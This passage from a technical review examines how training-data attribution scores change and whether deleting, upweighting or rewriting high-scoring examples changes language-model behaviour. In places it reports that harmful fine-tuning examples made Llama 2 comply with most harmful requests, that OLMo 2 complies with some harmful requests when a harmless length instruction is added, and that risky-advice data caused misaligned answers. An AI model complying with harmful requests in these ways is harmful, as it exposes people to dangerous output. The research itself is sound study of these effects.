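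Some of the large shifts may come from the choice of output. Random forests and nearest neighbours had the largest average shifts, and they are also the two model types that provide only probabilities. Hemmat and Fatemi convert these to log-odds, adding $10^{-9}$ to avoid dividing by zero. The log-odds are about 20.7 if all five of an input's nearest neighbours agree and about 2.2 if nine out of ten agree, so going from five neighbours to ten can change the output by more than 18 without changing the predicted class.

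A high BAC can also mislead, because a correlation does not measure size. Hemmat and Fatemi switch a support vector machine between two ways of setting its kernel width, a change they describe as cosmetic. On the Breast Cancer data, the switch left the top ten features identical and gave a DCE of zero. On the Wine data, they list the same switch among the large structural changes, even though its BAC was 0.96.

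A high DCE is also hard to interpret, because occlusion scores don't generally add up to the output. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore treat a high value as a reason to try another attribution method.

The tests used small datasets, with between 178 and 1,797 examples and at most 64 features. Wine has only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists for it must share at least seven. Every model used the same seed, so the tests didn't measure variation between seeds. A random forest retrained with a new seed would also show some shift, and without measuring it we can't tell how much of the 78.55 came from the change in depth.

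### Certified intervals for training-data scores

Researchers have also deliberately altered training-data attribution scores in experiments. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, try to guarantee how far such scores can move when the training data change. Instead of a single score, they report an interval:

$$\text{score} \pm \epsilon L.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how much the distribution of the training data may change, and $L$ is the most that the score can change per unit of $\epsilon$. Wasserstein distance measures the change in the distribution as the average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. Removing one of $n$ examples moves the distribution by at most the largest distance between any two possible data points, divided by $n$.

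For convex models such as logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that the interval covers the leave-one-out influence if $\epsilon$ is large enough for the allowed changes to include removing the example, but small enough for a linear approximation to hold. The interval therefore bounds the influence score recomputed on the training set without the example, not the change in the model's output.

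Li and colleagues have no such theorem for neural networks, so they apply the idea to TRAK scores, treating the network's gradients as fixed. TRAK gives heavy weight to directions in which the gradients vary little across the training set, so a small movement in one of these directions can change a score enormously. The intervals were too wide to be useful with ordinary distance, so they switched to a distance that counts movements in these directions as larger. This reduced $L$ from 77 million to about 1 million.

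They tested this on CIFAR-10, training only the last layer of a ResNet-18. They call a ranking of two scores certified if the scores' intervals don't overlap, so that no allowed change can reverse their order. Using the new distance, they certified 68.7% of ranking pairs, compared with 0% using ordinary distance.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not state the $\epsilon$ used to obtain the 68.7%. A small enough $\epsilon$ would certify every pair whose scores differ, and a large enough one would certify none. The two distances also have different units, so the same $\epsilon$ allows different changes to the data. Part of the improvement comes from excluding the changes that make certification hardest.

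The intervals are widest for unusual examples, because their width grows with the square root of self-influence. When Li and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, the mislabelled images had on average 5.12 times the self-influence of the others. An example with 5.12 times the self-influence has an interval about 2.3 times as wide.

The certificates cover changes in the training data, but not a new seed or different damping. They also don't cover retraining the whole network, because that would change the gradients, which the method treats as fixed. So if an attribution score rises tenfold between two versions of a model, the certificates can't rule out any of these as the cause.

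A certificate also does not show that an example affects the model. Ranking training examples alphabetically by file name would give the same order however the images changed, but it would not measure their influence. When Li and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples from a set of handwritten digits, test loss rose 2.1 times as fast as when they removed random ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the top-ranked images did not consistently lower accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these images were outliers or had wrong labels, so an example can rank high without helping the model to classify correctly.

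## When has an example's influence been measured to change?

Some large changes in attribution scores reflect real changes in an example's effect on the model during training. Researchers can test this by measuring the leave-one-out effect at several checkpoints. There are few such experiments because they require pairs of training runs that differ only in whether they include the example.

### One passage, followed to the end of training

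Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 language models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters. They used eight seeds, with four models per seed. The four had identical weights until step 200 of 9,536, when Speck and Shepard changed one of the 256 rows of text in the training batch:

- One model received a passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist for the Beatles. It was 194 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words).
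- Another received an equally long passage about Jimmie Nicol, who really did stand in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. His full name appears four times in the training text.
- A third received 194 tokens of random characters.
- The fourth, called the twin, kept the original row.

All four trained on the same data in the same order, except for this row. The two fluent passages changed the batch's gradient by almost the same amount (within 0.14%).

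To find out whether a model had learned its passage, Speck and Shepard compared it with the model that had seen the other fluent passage. The table shows how much better the first model predicted its own passage, in nats per token:

| Passage | After 50 steps | At the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Nicol (real) | 0.044 | −0.009 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

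The early advantage appeared in all eight seeds for both passages. By the end, neither difference was statistically significant. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the test would detect 80% of the time.

The evidence that the effect faded is good for the Harrington passage but weak for the Nicol passage. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the final effect of about −0.01 to 0.03 nats for Harrington, which excludes the early effect of 0.039. For Nicol the interval is about −0.07 to 0.05, so the early effect of 0.044 could have lasted to the end. Speck and Shepard label these measurements exploratory because they added them after seeing their main results.

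The comparison leaves out the effect of anything the two passages have in common. Both describe an obscure musician who auditioned at Abbey Road, played with the Beatles and later went bankrupt, so training on one may help a model predict the other. Removing a passage altogether could therefore have a larger effect.

The experiment covers one model size, one corpus, one injection step and one pair of fluent passages. More seeds would reduce the noise but wouldn't show whether the effect of other passages fades in the same way.

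### A misleading control

Using the twin as the control would have reversed Speck and Shepard's conclusion about when the passage had an effect, even though the twin seems the more natural control because it saw neither passage. At the final step, models that had seen one fluent passage differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on the other passage, which neither had seen. The difference had the same sign in all eight seeds and was significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.013). Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift that the injected runs share.

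The shared drift arose partly because the injected rows had 830 other tokens in common, none of them from the original row. Comparing two injected models cancels the effect of this shared text and any other drift they share.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, and added 7,814 documents to the data. The control was the developer's released model, trained on the same data without those documents. They chose each added document by coin toss from a pair similar in source, length and difficulty.

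Banaei and colleagues compared research papers they had inserted once into the training data with partner papers that neither the new model nor the released model had trained on. The new model predicted the partners better than the released model did, by 0.042 nats per token, and the gain for the inserted papers was 0.023 nats per token larger. About 90% of the inserted text came from research papers, which probably made the new model better at predicting such papers in general. Without the partners, an analyst would have credited this general improvement to the individual documents.

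### How quickly the effect fades

Banaei and colleagues also measured the effect at 24 checkpoints, 1,000 updates apart. It was close to zero until the model trained on a document, then rose sharply and declined:

| When the document went in | Peak effect, nats per token | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.018 nats in both rows. The early documents had a larger effect at first, when the learning rate was higher, but lost more of it because more training followed. These two differences nearly cancel under this learning-rate schedule, so from the final model alone it would look as if the early documents' effect had not faded at all. The differences might not cancel under another schedule.

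The first checkpoint after each insertion came an average of 495 updates later, so the true peaks were higher than the measured ones and the shares left at the end were smaller. For an early document, a correct measure of influence would therefore fall by a factor of about five or more between the peak and the end. All the documents were added in the same run, so the results are average effects when the documents are added together, not the effect of adding one document alone.

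Changing the number of copies can produce an even larger real change. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers between one and 32 times, each extra copy added about as much to the effect as the first, although near-copies can make a single example redundant. The effect rose from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.328 for 16, about fourteenfold.

The average effect of training documents can stay about the same while the effects of individual documents change. After the developer's full post-training recipe, which turns the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. But the effects for individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, which means many of the documents that had the largest effects before no longer did afterwards. Some of this change may be noise.

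Earlier work also found forgetting. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, report that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps and is slower with larger batches. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated forgetting without retraining. They compared a language model's improvement on a batch it had trained on with its improvement on held-out text over the same period. This works if the two would have improved equally without training on the batch. In the Pythia family, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, so examples' influence may fade faster in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 than in the models that companies release.

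### Why later training can erase an effect

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study the effect of removing an example from the particular step that used it. For plain gradient descent, if training used example $z$ at step $s$ and ended at step $T$, that use reduced the final loss on the query by approximately

$$\eta_s\, \nabla L_{\text{query}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

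Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, and $H_k$ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The training gradient determines the original change to the parameters, and each later step multiplies the part of that change in a direction with curvature $h$ by $1-\eta_k h$.

If $\eta_k h$ is 0.001 at every step, less than 0.01% of the push remains after 9,300 steps, whereas all of it remains if $\eta_k h$ is zero. Later examples on the same subject add curvature in the directions that $z$ affected, so they reduce $z$'s influence. Wang and colleagues explain that an early text about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar texts follow it.

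An ordinary influence function can't show how an example's influence changes during training, because it uses only the final weights and gives identical examples the same score regardless of when the model saw them. It could give the Harrington passage a high score at the end of training even if the exposure at step 200 no longer had any effect.

Wang and colleagues used their own approximation to estimate influence throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The estimated average influence on the validation loss was high very briefly at the start, low for a long period, and high again towards the end. They didn't confirm this curve by removing batches one at a time, but they found that selecting high-quality batches only in the two high-influence periods, which made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as selecting them throughout.

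This pattern doesn't contradict the nearly equal final effects in OLMo. Wang and colleagues estimated a batch's effect on general validation text, whereas Banaei and colleagues measured a document's effect on the model's prediction of that document.

### Distance between weights and change in behaviour

In the GPT-2 experiment, the injected models' weights moved further from their twins' while the effect on the passage faded. The table gives two measures for the models that saw the Harrington passage. The first is the average size of the difference in training loss between a model and its twin. The second is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their weights:

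| Step | Difference in training loss, nats | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 250 | 0.0063 | 1.38 |
| About 300 | 0.0101 | 8.72 |
| About 5,000 | 0.0018 | 219.7 |
| Last | 0.0014 | 236.9 |

The distance grew about 170-fold after the first of these checkpoints. The formula from Wang and colleagues suggests that a small displacement can grow where the curvature is negative, because $1-\eta_k h$ is then greater than one. With $\eta_k h = -0.0005$, the displacement would grow about a hundredfold in 9,300 steps. If the loss on the passage hardly depends on that direction, the weights can move a long way without changing how well the model predicts the passage. This account is rough because the formula describes plain gradient descent, and GPT-2's optimiser was AdamW.

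The difference in training loss also changed unevenly. It was 0.00007 nats at step 210 and more than 150 times larger at step 280. A developer who measured it at those two steps would have seen a large, real increase, although nobody had changed the data in between.

Speck and Shepard measured the loss barrier between two models to judge whether distant weights meant different models. They took 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two models' weights and computed the loss of the model at each point on held-out text. The barrier is the largest gap between this loss and a straight line drawn between the losses of the two end models. If both end models have a loss of 3.20 and the worst intermediate model has a loss of 3.35, the barrier is 0.15. A low barrier means the two models lie in nearly the same basin of the loss.

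For scale, they made the same measurements between twins with different seeds:

| Measure | Injected model and its twin | Twins with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier, nats | 0.148 | 4.930 | 3.0% |

The injection moved the weights nearly half as far as a new seed did, but the resulting models were much more alike when measured by the barrier.

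Both ratios need careful interpretation because differences in how two networks order their hidden units inflate the distance between models trained from different seeds, but not the distance between an injected model and its twin, which started from the same weights. Speck and Shepard therefore treat 44.1% as a lower bound.

They also treat the roughly fifteenfold gap between the two percentages as a lower bound, but that is less certain. Averaging the weights of mismatched units damages a network, so matching the units first would probably reduce the barrier between seeds and raise the 3.0% too.

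They also warn that the barrier between seeds has limited room to grow, whereas distance has no comparable ceiling. The loss between two seeds already rises to about 8.1 nats, and guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give about 10.8. The method could also miss a narrow peak because it measures the loss at only 21 points.

The distance hardly depended on what the new row contained. At every saved checkpoint, the distances for the models that saw the Nicol passage or random characters were within 2% of the distance for the Harrington models. The experiment's main, pre-registered test compared the barriers for the two fluent passages and found no significant difference (0.007 nats, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.032).

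Influence functions, TracIn, datamodels and TRAK all estimate changes in a model's outputs, which is the kind of change that Speck and Shepard found to be small. Their result is a reason not to use the distance between weights as a substitute for influence. They do not conclude that attribution methods contradict one another.

### When influence peaks or reverses

An example's influence may also rise again or change sign. Hoogland and colleagues derive this from singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models in which more than one set of weights fits best. In this theory, learning can move abruptly from one type of solution to another, and the probability is divided between the two during the transition.

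They measure influence with Bayesian influence functions. If the target is the log-probability of the query, the score is the covariance between the losses on the training example and the query across the sampled models. During a transition, this covariance has two parts:

$$\text{Cov} = \text{average covariance within each solution} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_z\,\Delta_{\text{query}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the new solution, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the differences in average loss between the solutions, one for the example and one for the query. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.01, and both losses are 1 nat lower in the new solution. When $\pi$ is 0.01, the score is about 0.02. When $\pi$ is 0.5, it is 0.26, thirteen times as high. It returns to 0.02 when $\pi$ reaches 0.99, so measuring the score only at two checkpoints, one on either side of the transition,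 could miss the peak.

If the query's loss were 1 nat higher in the new solution instead, the score would be −0.24 at the midpoint. An example that helps slightly within each solution would then appear harmful during the transition. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge a theoretical gap between this Bayesian account and ordinary training.

One experiment tested the prediction that an example's influence changes during training, using a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally similar species such as dogs and cats. Retraining without the dog example showed that its effect on other examples changed over time and could reverse. The dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it while it was separating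 mammals from birds.

Retraining measured this reversal directly, so it doesn't depend on an estimator. The Bayesian scores followed a similar pattern, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, for the published comparison, Hoogland and colleagues chose the sampler settings whose scores correlated best with the retraining results. A separate mathematical derivation for this network gave a similar pattern without a sampler.

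They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at different points in training. Removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the network learn about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 3,000 hindered this the most. Both times matched extremes in the estimated influence. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. They added up the change in loss only during each 100-epoch window, so the test doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The training data had only eight examples, so removing one is a far larger change than removing one document from a language model's training data.

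Reversals are a problem for methods such as TracIn that add up influence over training. Suppose an example contributes 0.050 early and −0.048 later, for a total of 0.002. If the later contribution is −0.030 in another run, the total is 0.020. The score is ten times higher because the later contribution cancels less of the early one, which is the same in both runs.

For language models, much of the evidence comes from the estimator alone. Hoogland and colleagues applied it to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and grouped tokens by their role in the text. Very early in training, opening brackets appeared to help the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but later each appeared to hinder learning of the other. Influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked at about step 30,000 and then fell. The study used correlations instead of covariances,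 so these curves don't measure changes in nats.

To examine the repeated patterns more closely, they trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They looked for induction heads, parts of the model that continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text. A standard measure of these heads began to rise just before the estimated influence between repeated sequences rose sharply, which is independent support for the timing of that change. But the repeated sequences were synthetic test data, so the result doesn't measure the effect of removing a training example.

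Hoogland and colleagues found causal evidence that timing matters by intervening in the training of a smaller model, with 3 million parameters. They multiplied the loss on tokens in repeated patterns by four, for 500 steps at a time. Doing this very early delayed the formation of induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. When the intervention began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the heads formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of at about step 7,000.

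The same data therefore had different effects at different stages, in an order that broadly matched the estimated influence. But the intervention changed the weight of a whole class of tokens, so it doesn't validate the score of any single training example. All the runs also used the same initial weights and data order, so we don't know how much the timing would vary between seeds.

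## Does acting on high-scoring examples change behaviour?

Few developers can retrain a language model thousands of times to measure the effect of one example, so researchers usually run an intervention test on a group of examples, which takes less compute. They change the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. Then they repeat the test, making the same change to a random group of the same size.

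The change can be deletion, upweighting (multiplying the examples' loss by two, say) or rewriting, which keeps each prompt but replaces its response. If $B$ is the behaviour metric, the benefit of choosing examples by score is

$$B(\text{selected examples changed}) - B(\text{random examples changed}).$$

Suppose a model abstains on 40% of unanswerable questions. Deleting the 1,000 highest-scoring examples lowers this to 34%, but deleting 1,000 random examples lowers it to 33%. Both deletions reduced abstention, but the scores did not help to find the examples that contributed most to it.

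### Early negative results

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples changed behaviour as a group. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone.

The researchers then checked whether the training example that scored highest for a harmful reply was itself harmful. When 8% of the training data was harmful, three gradient-based estimators passed this check at most 7.3% of the time for Llama 2, no better than chance, and between 10% and 21% for Mistral. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, passed at least 96% of the time.

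Li and colleagues attribute the failure of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertain convergence, and the weak link between changes in a model's weights and changes in its behaviour. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues also found that standard influence functions failed to find harmful training records, and they propose scoring individual tokens instead.

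The check favours methods that look for similar text, because it is based on the assumption that the harmful examples are the most influential. But twenty harmful examples can have a large combined effect even if a harmless example has a larger effect than any one of them.

### Deleting a quarter of the data

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published a broader test, *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. They took a version of OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, from before its developer fine-tuned it as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data. To save compute, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

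They studied seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

They ranked the 25,000 examples for each behaviour using influence functions, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations), a comparison of how fine-tuning shifted those activations, and a language model that rated every example. They then deleted the top 10%, or 25% in a second round, and retrained the model.

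For most behaviours, deleting examples chosen by any of these rankings worked no better than deleting random ones. Refusal was the exception. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained for that test resembled the original model on every other behaviour too, so its fine-tuning had probably gone badly.

Deleting 10% of the examples did not make the model say phrases like "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is particularly surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contain such a phrase, so the deletion was about fifty times larger than it needed to be to remove them all.

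The rankings were not useless in general. As a check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Like the poisoned-data test in *f-INE*, this check has a known culprit. They deleted 6,000 examples by each method:

| Deleted by | Share of the risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
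|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Deleting the examples chosen by influence functions worked barely better than deleting random ones, and with 800 answers per model, the gap is only about one standard error. The activation method halved the rate again, even though it deleted fewer of the risky examples than influence functions did. The number of "correct" examples a method finds is therefore a poor predictor of what deleting them will do.

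Rosser and Lee then trained the original model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. They suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-style data brings that persona out. They consider it less likely that each example teaches a little of every behaviour.

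One reader called the title mildly misleading, and one of the researchers conceded that the work is not evidence about filtering pretraining data. Another reader pointed out that the training stage before fine-tuning had already used data much like the fine-tuning set. Rosser and Lee had already repeated part of the experiment from an earlier checkpoint for this reason. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they expected.

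A third reader challenged Rosser and Lee's finding that the model used bold just as often after they stripped the bold markers from their training data. In the reader's quick replication, removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader also found that the original model already used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, perhaps because the questions differed.

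The fine-tuned model was also a weak assistant. Only 49% of its answers were judged usable, compared with 98% for the official version. The study tested each behaviour with only 100 questions, so small effects would be hard to see. For a yes-or-no measure near 50%, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The study is good evidence against large, easily removed effects, but not against small ones.

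### Rewriting works where deletion does not

The experiments in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* resemble the abstention example used so far. The target quantity was the average log-probability of abstention replies to 300 questions, most of which had no known answer or contained a false premise. The behaviour metric was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

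The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. For each model, they used influence functions to pick the 1,600 examples (2.5%) estimated to help abstention most and the 1,600 estimated to harm it most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses, and retrained with the data in the same order.

Deleting high-scoring examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. If the scores were right, deleting helpful examples would reduce abstention and doubling their weight would increase it, with the opposite results for harmful ones. Using larger weights or larger groups did not produce a consistent trend.

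Rewriting had much clearer effects. Replacing responses with abstentions raised recall, and replacing them with compliant replies lowered it. The table shows recall after rewriting towards abstention:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
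| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

The pattern was similar when the researchers used refusals of harmful requests as the target for OLMo2-7B. The unmodified model had a safety score of 0.841 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Doubling the weight of supposedly helpful examples lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of supposedly harmful ones raised it to 0.863. Both changes were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Deleting either group gave a score of 0.825.

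Rewriting the helpful examples' responses as compliant replies lowered the score to 0.416. But doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631, so about half of the drop came from the rewriting itself rather than the choice of examples.

### What the sign reversal shows

At a fixed checkpoint, rewriting changed the scores of the supposedly harmful examples from negative to positive. This is consistent with the rise in abstention, but it does not show that the original scores correctly predicted the effect of deleting those examples.

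Deletion takes away the old response, whereas rewriting takes it away and adds a new one. If effects are small enough to add up, and $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the true effects of the two responses, then

$$\text{effect of deletion} = -s_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{effect of rewriting} = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose $s_{\text{old}}$ is −0.001 nats and $s_{\text{new}}$ is 0.050. Rewriting then raises the target by 0.051 nats, of which only 0.001 comes from removing the old response. The original score could therefore be badly wrong, even in its sign, without changing the outcome much.

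We'd also expect this reversal in the score from the text alone. The new responses are abstentions, like the replies in the query, so training on them should push the model towards those replies.

The scores did help the researchers find examples worth rewriting. Examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve questions with no clear answer. When the researchers instead chose examples by how strongly the model's activations indicated an unanswerable question, rewriting the responses to abstain had much less effect, probably because many of them already abstained. Using influence scores, they found related prompts whose responses left more room for change. This is useful for editing a dataset, but it doesn't show that the scores can predict what happens when an example is missing.

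### Cases where removal worked

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 refuses certain harmful requests, but sometimes complies when the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The model learned this behaviour during preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

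Their probe measures the direction in which the model's activations differ between harmful replies and refusals. They score each of the 378,341 preference pairs by how closely the difference between its two responses aligns with that direction. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the work, describes the five top-ranked pairs. In all five, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the labels appeared to be swapped.

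Xiao and Aranguri deleted the top-ranked pairs, or switched their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training. Without any intervention, 7.63% of replies to the test prompts were harmful. The table shows the percentage afterwards:

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
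| Gradient-based | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Deleting the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut harmful replies by about 62%, compared with only 13% for deleting 30,000 random pairs, so most of the benefit of deletion came from the ranking. Switching the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful replies by 78%, compared with 35% for switching 30,000 random pairs, so a good part of that reduction would have occurred without the ranking.

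The results after random deletions also give a rough idea of the noise. They ranged from 6.67% to 8.18% with no clear trend, a wider spread than the published error margins of about half a point would suggest. Those margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The 62% cut is far larger than this spread, but the difference between deleting 12,000 and 30,000 of the probe's pairs (3.30% and 2.86%) is much smaller than it.

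Refusal was also the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out. Perhaps refusals depend on a fairly distinct set of examples, while models can learn bold text or even-handedness from almost any assistant-style data. That can't fully explain it, because deleting examples chosen by influence functions had little effect on refusal in OLMo2-7B. Filtering may be easier with preference pairs, since training on a mislabelled pair directly rewards the wrong reply over the right one.

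Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on pretraining data in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They sampled about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents behind Olmo 3 and estimated how much each influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). Literature and other writing about people had unusually high influence on SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations.

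Retraining Olmo 3 without these documents would have cost too much, so the team used unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove what it learned from chosen texts. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara*, the project's website, reports that unlearning the 200 most influential documents in a topic lowered SocialIQA accuracy more than unlearning five times as many random documents from the same topic, with a median difference of 1.6 percentage points. Both sets came from the same topic, so the scores must have captured something beyond subject matter.

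On the other benchmarks, the effects were weaker, absent or reversed. The abstract reproduced by MATS, a research training programme, calls the result "partial causal validation" and adds that the selective effect also appeared in two other open models. Unlearning is an easier test for an influence function than retraining, because unlearning and influence functions both start from the finished weights. A model trained without the 200 documents might have learned the same skills from other texts.

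### Why a failed removal doesn't prove the score wrong

When deleting high-scoring examples changes nothing, the scores may be artefacts. But accurate scores can lead to the same result.

One reason is that other examples can teach the same behaviour. Suppose 1,000 examples teach a model to abstain on false premises, and any 200 of them would be enough. Deleting the 500 with the highest scores then has no effect. TracIn could still give all 500 a substantial positive score, because the training steps on them reduced the loss. The scores would correctly describe how this model learned, but a model trained without those examples would have learned the same behaviour from the other 500.

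Rosser and Lee's misalignment test shows that the examples left after deletion can sustain much of a behaviour. Deletion guided by influence functions left 1,751 of the 6,000 risky examples in place, and the model still gave misaligned answers about two-thirds as often as before. Data from an earlier stage of training can also substitute for the deleted examples, and deleting fine-tuning examples doesn't remove it.

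Adding examples can reveal an effect that removing them would miss because other examples teach the same behaviour. Rosser and Lee added the top-scoring quarter of their refusal examples to the coding-only dataset, which had not taught the model to refuse, and refusals returned. This test would be much less informative for a behaviour that training on the coding problems already produces.

The effects of removing examples one at a time also may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a model needs one example to recognise false premises and another to learn the reply "I don't know". With both, the target quantity is 0.02 nats higher than with either one alone or with neither. Each example therefore has a true leave-one-out effect of 0.02 nats. Their scores add up to 0.04, but removing both lowers the target quantity by only 0.02. When examples are redundant, removing the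 whole group instead has a larger effect than the sum of their leave-one-out effects.

The target quantity may also change while the behaviour metric stays the same. In the abstention experiments, the target was the log-probability of particular sentences, while the metric counted any reply that a judge recognised as an abstention. Suppose a model has a 0.40 probability of abstaining on a question, spread over hundreds of wordings, and the query's wording has a probability of 0.001. A training example that doubles the latter probability raises the target by 0.69 nats on that question. If the extra probability comes from other ways of abstaining, the model still abstains 40% of the time.

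Deleting the high-scoring examples could lower the target log-probability by the predicted amount without changing the abstention rate. An analyst who measures only the abstention rate would wrongly conclude that the estimator was inaccurate. Measuring the log-probability after retraining as well shows whether the prediction was wrong or the log-probability was a poor proxy for the behaviour.

### Why a successful removal doesn't confirm a tenfold rise

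A successful removal test shows that some of the highest-ranked examples affect the model. But like the linear datamodeling score, the test uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change its result.

Suppose a group's average score rises from 0.002 to 0.02 between two versions of a model, and deleting the group from the second version's training data lowers abstention by three points more than deleting random examples does. The ranking passes this test. But if the same deletion has the same effect on the first version, the model's reliance on the group hasn't changed on this metric, even though the group's score rose tenfold. Testing only the second version can't show whether reliance increased.

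Xiao and Aranguri's results show that a ranking reveals little about the size of an effect. Deleting the probe's top 3,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by 0.83 percentage points per thousand pairs. Deleting the next 9,000 cut it by 0.20 points per thousand, and the next 18,000 by 0.02. The probe ranked these groups in the right order, although the last figure is mostly noise. But its scores are cosines, which don't predict how many harmful replies a deletion will prevent.

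A change in behaviour after deleting a group of high-scoring examples is also weak evidence that any one of them mattered. The harmful rate would have fallen just as far if only 5,000 of the 30,000 deleted pairs had any effect and the other 25,000 had high scores but contributed nothing.

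## How can a particular change be tested?

Testing a change in an attribution score takes the least compute if the analyst starts with checks that need no training. The analyst first states the change in absolute units and recomputes both scores under identical conditions. The analyst then compares the change with the variation between seeds and corrects for the number of examples searched. Retraining without the data comes last because it takes the most compute.

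### Step 1: State the change in absolute units

The analyst converts both scores to the same sign convention, divides each by its training set size if the estimator requires it, and subtracts the earlier score from the later one. For the treaty example, whose score rose from 0.002 to 0.02, the change is 0.018 nats. The ratio of the two scores is a poor guide because noise alone makes the scores of about 6% of examples with no influence appear to grow at least tenfold.

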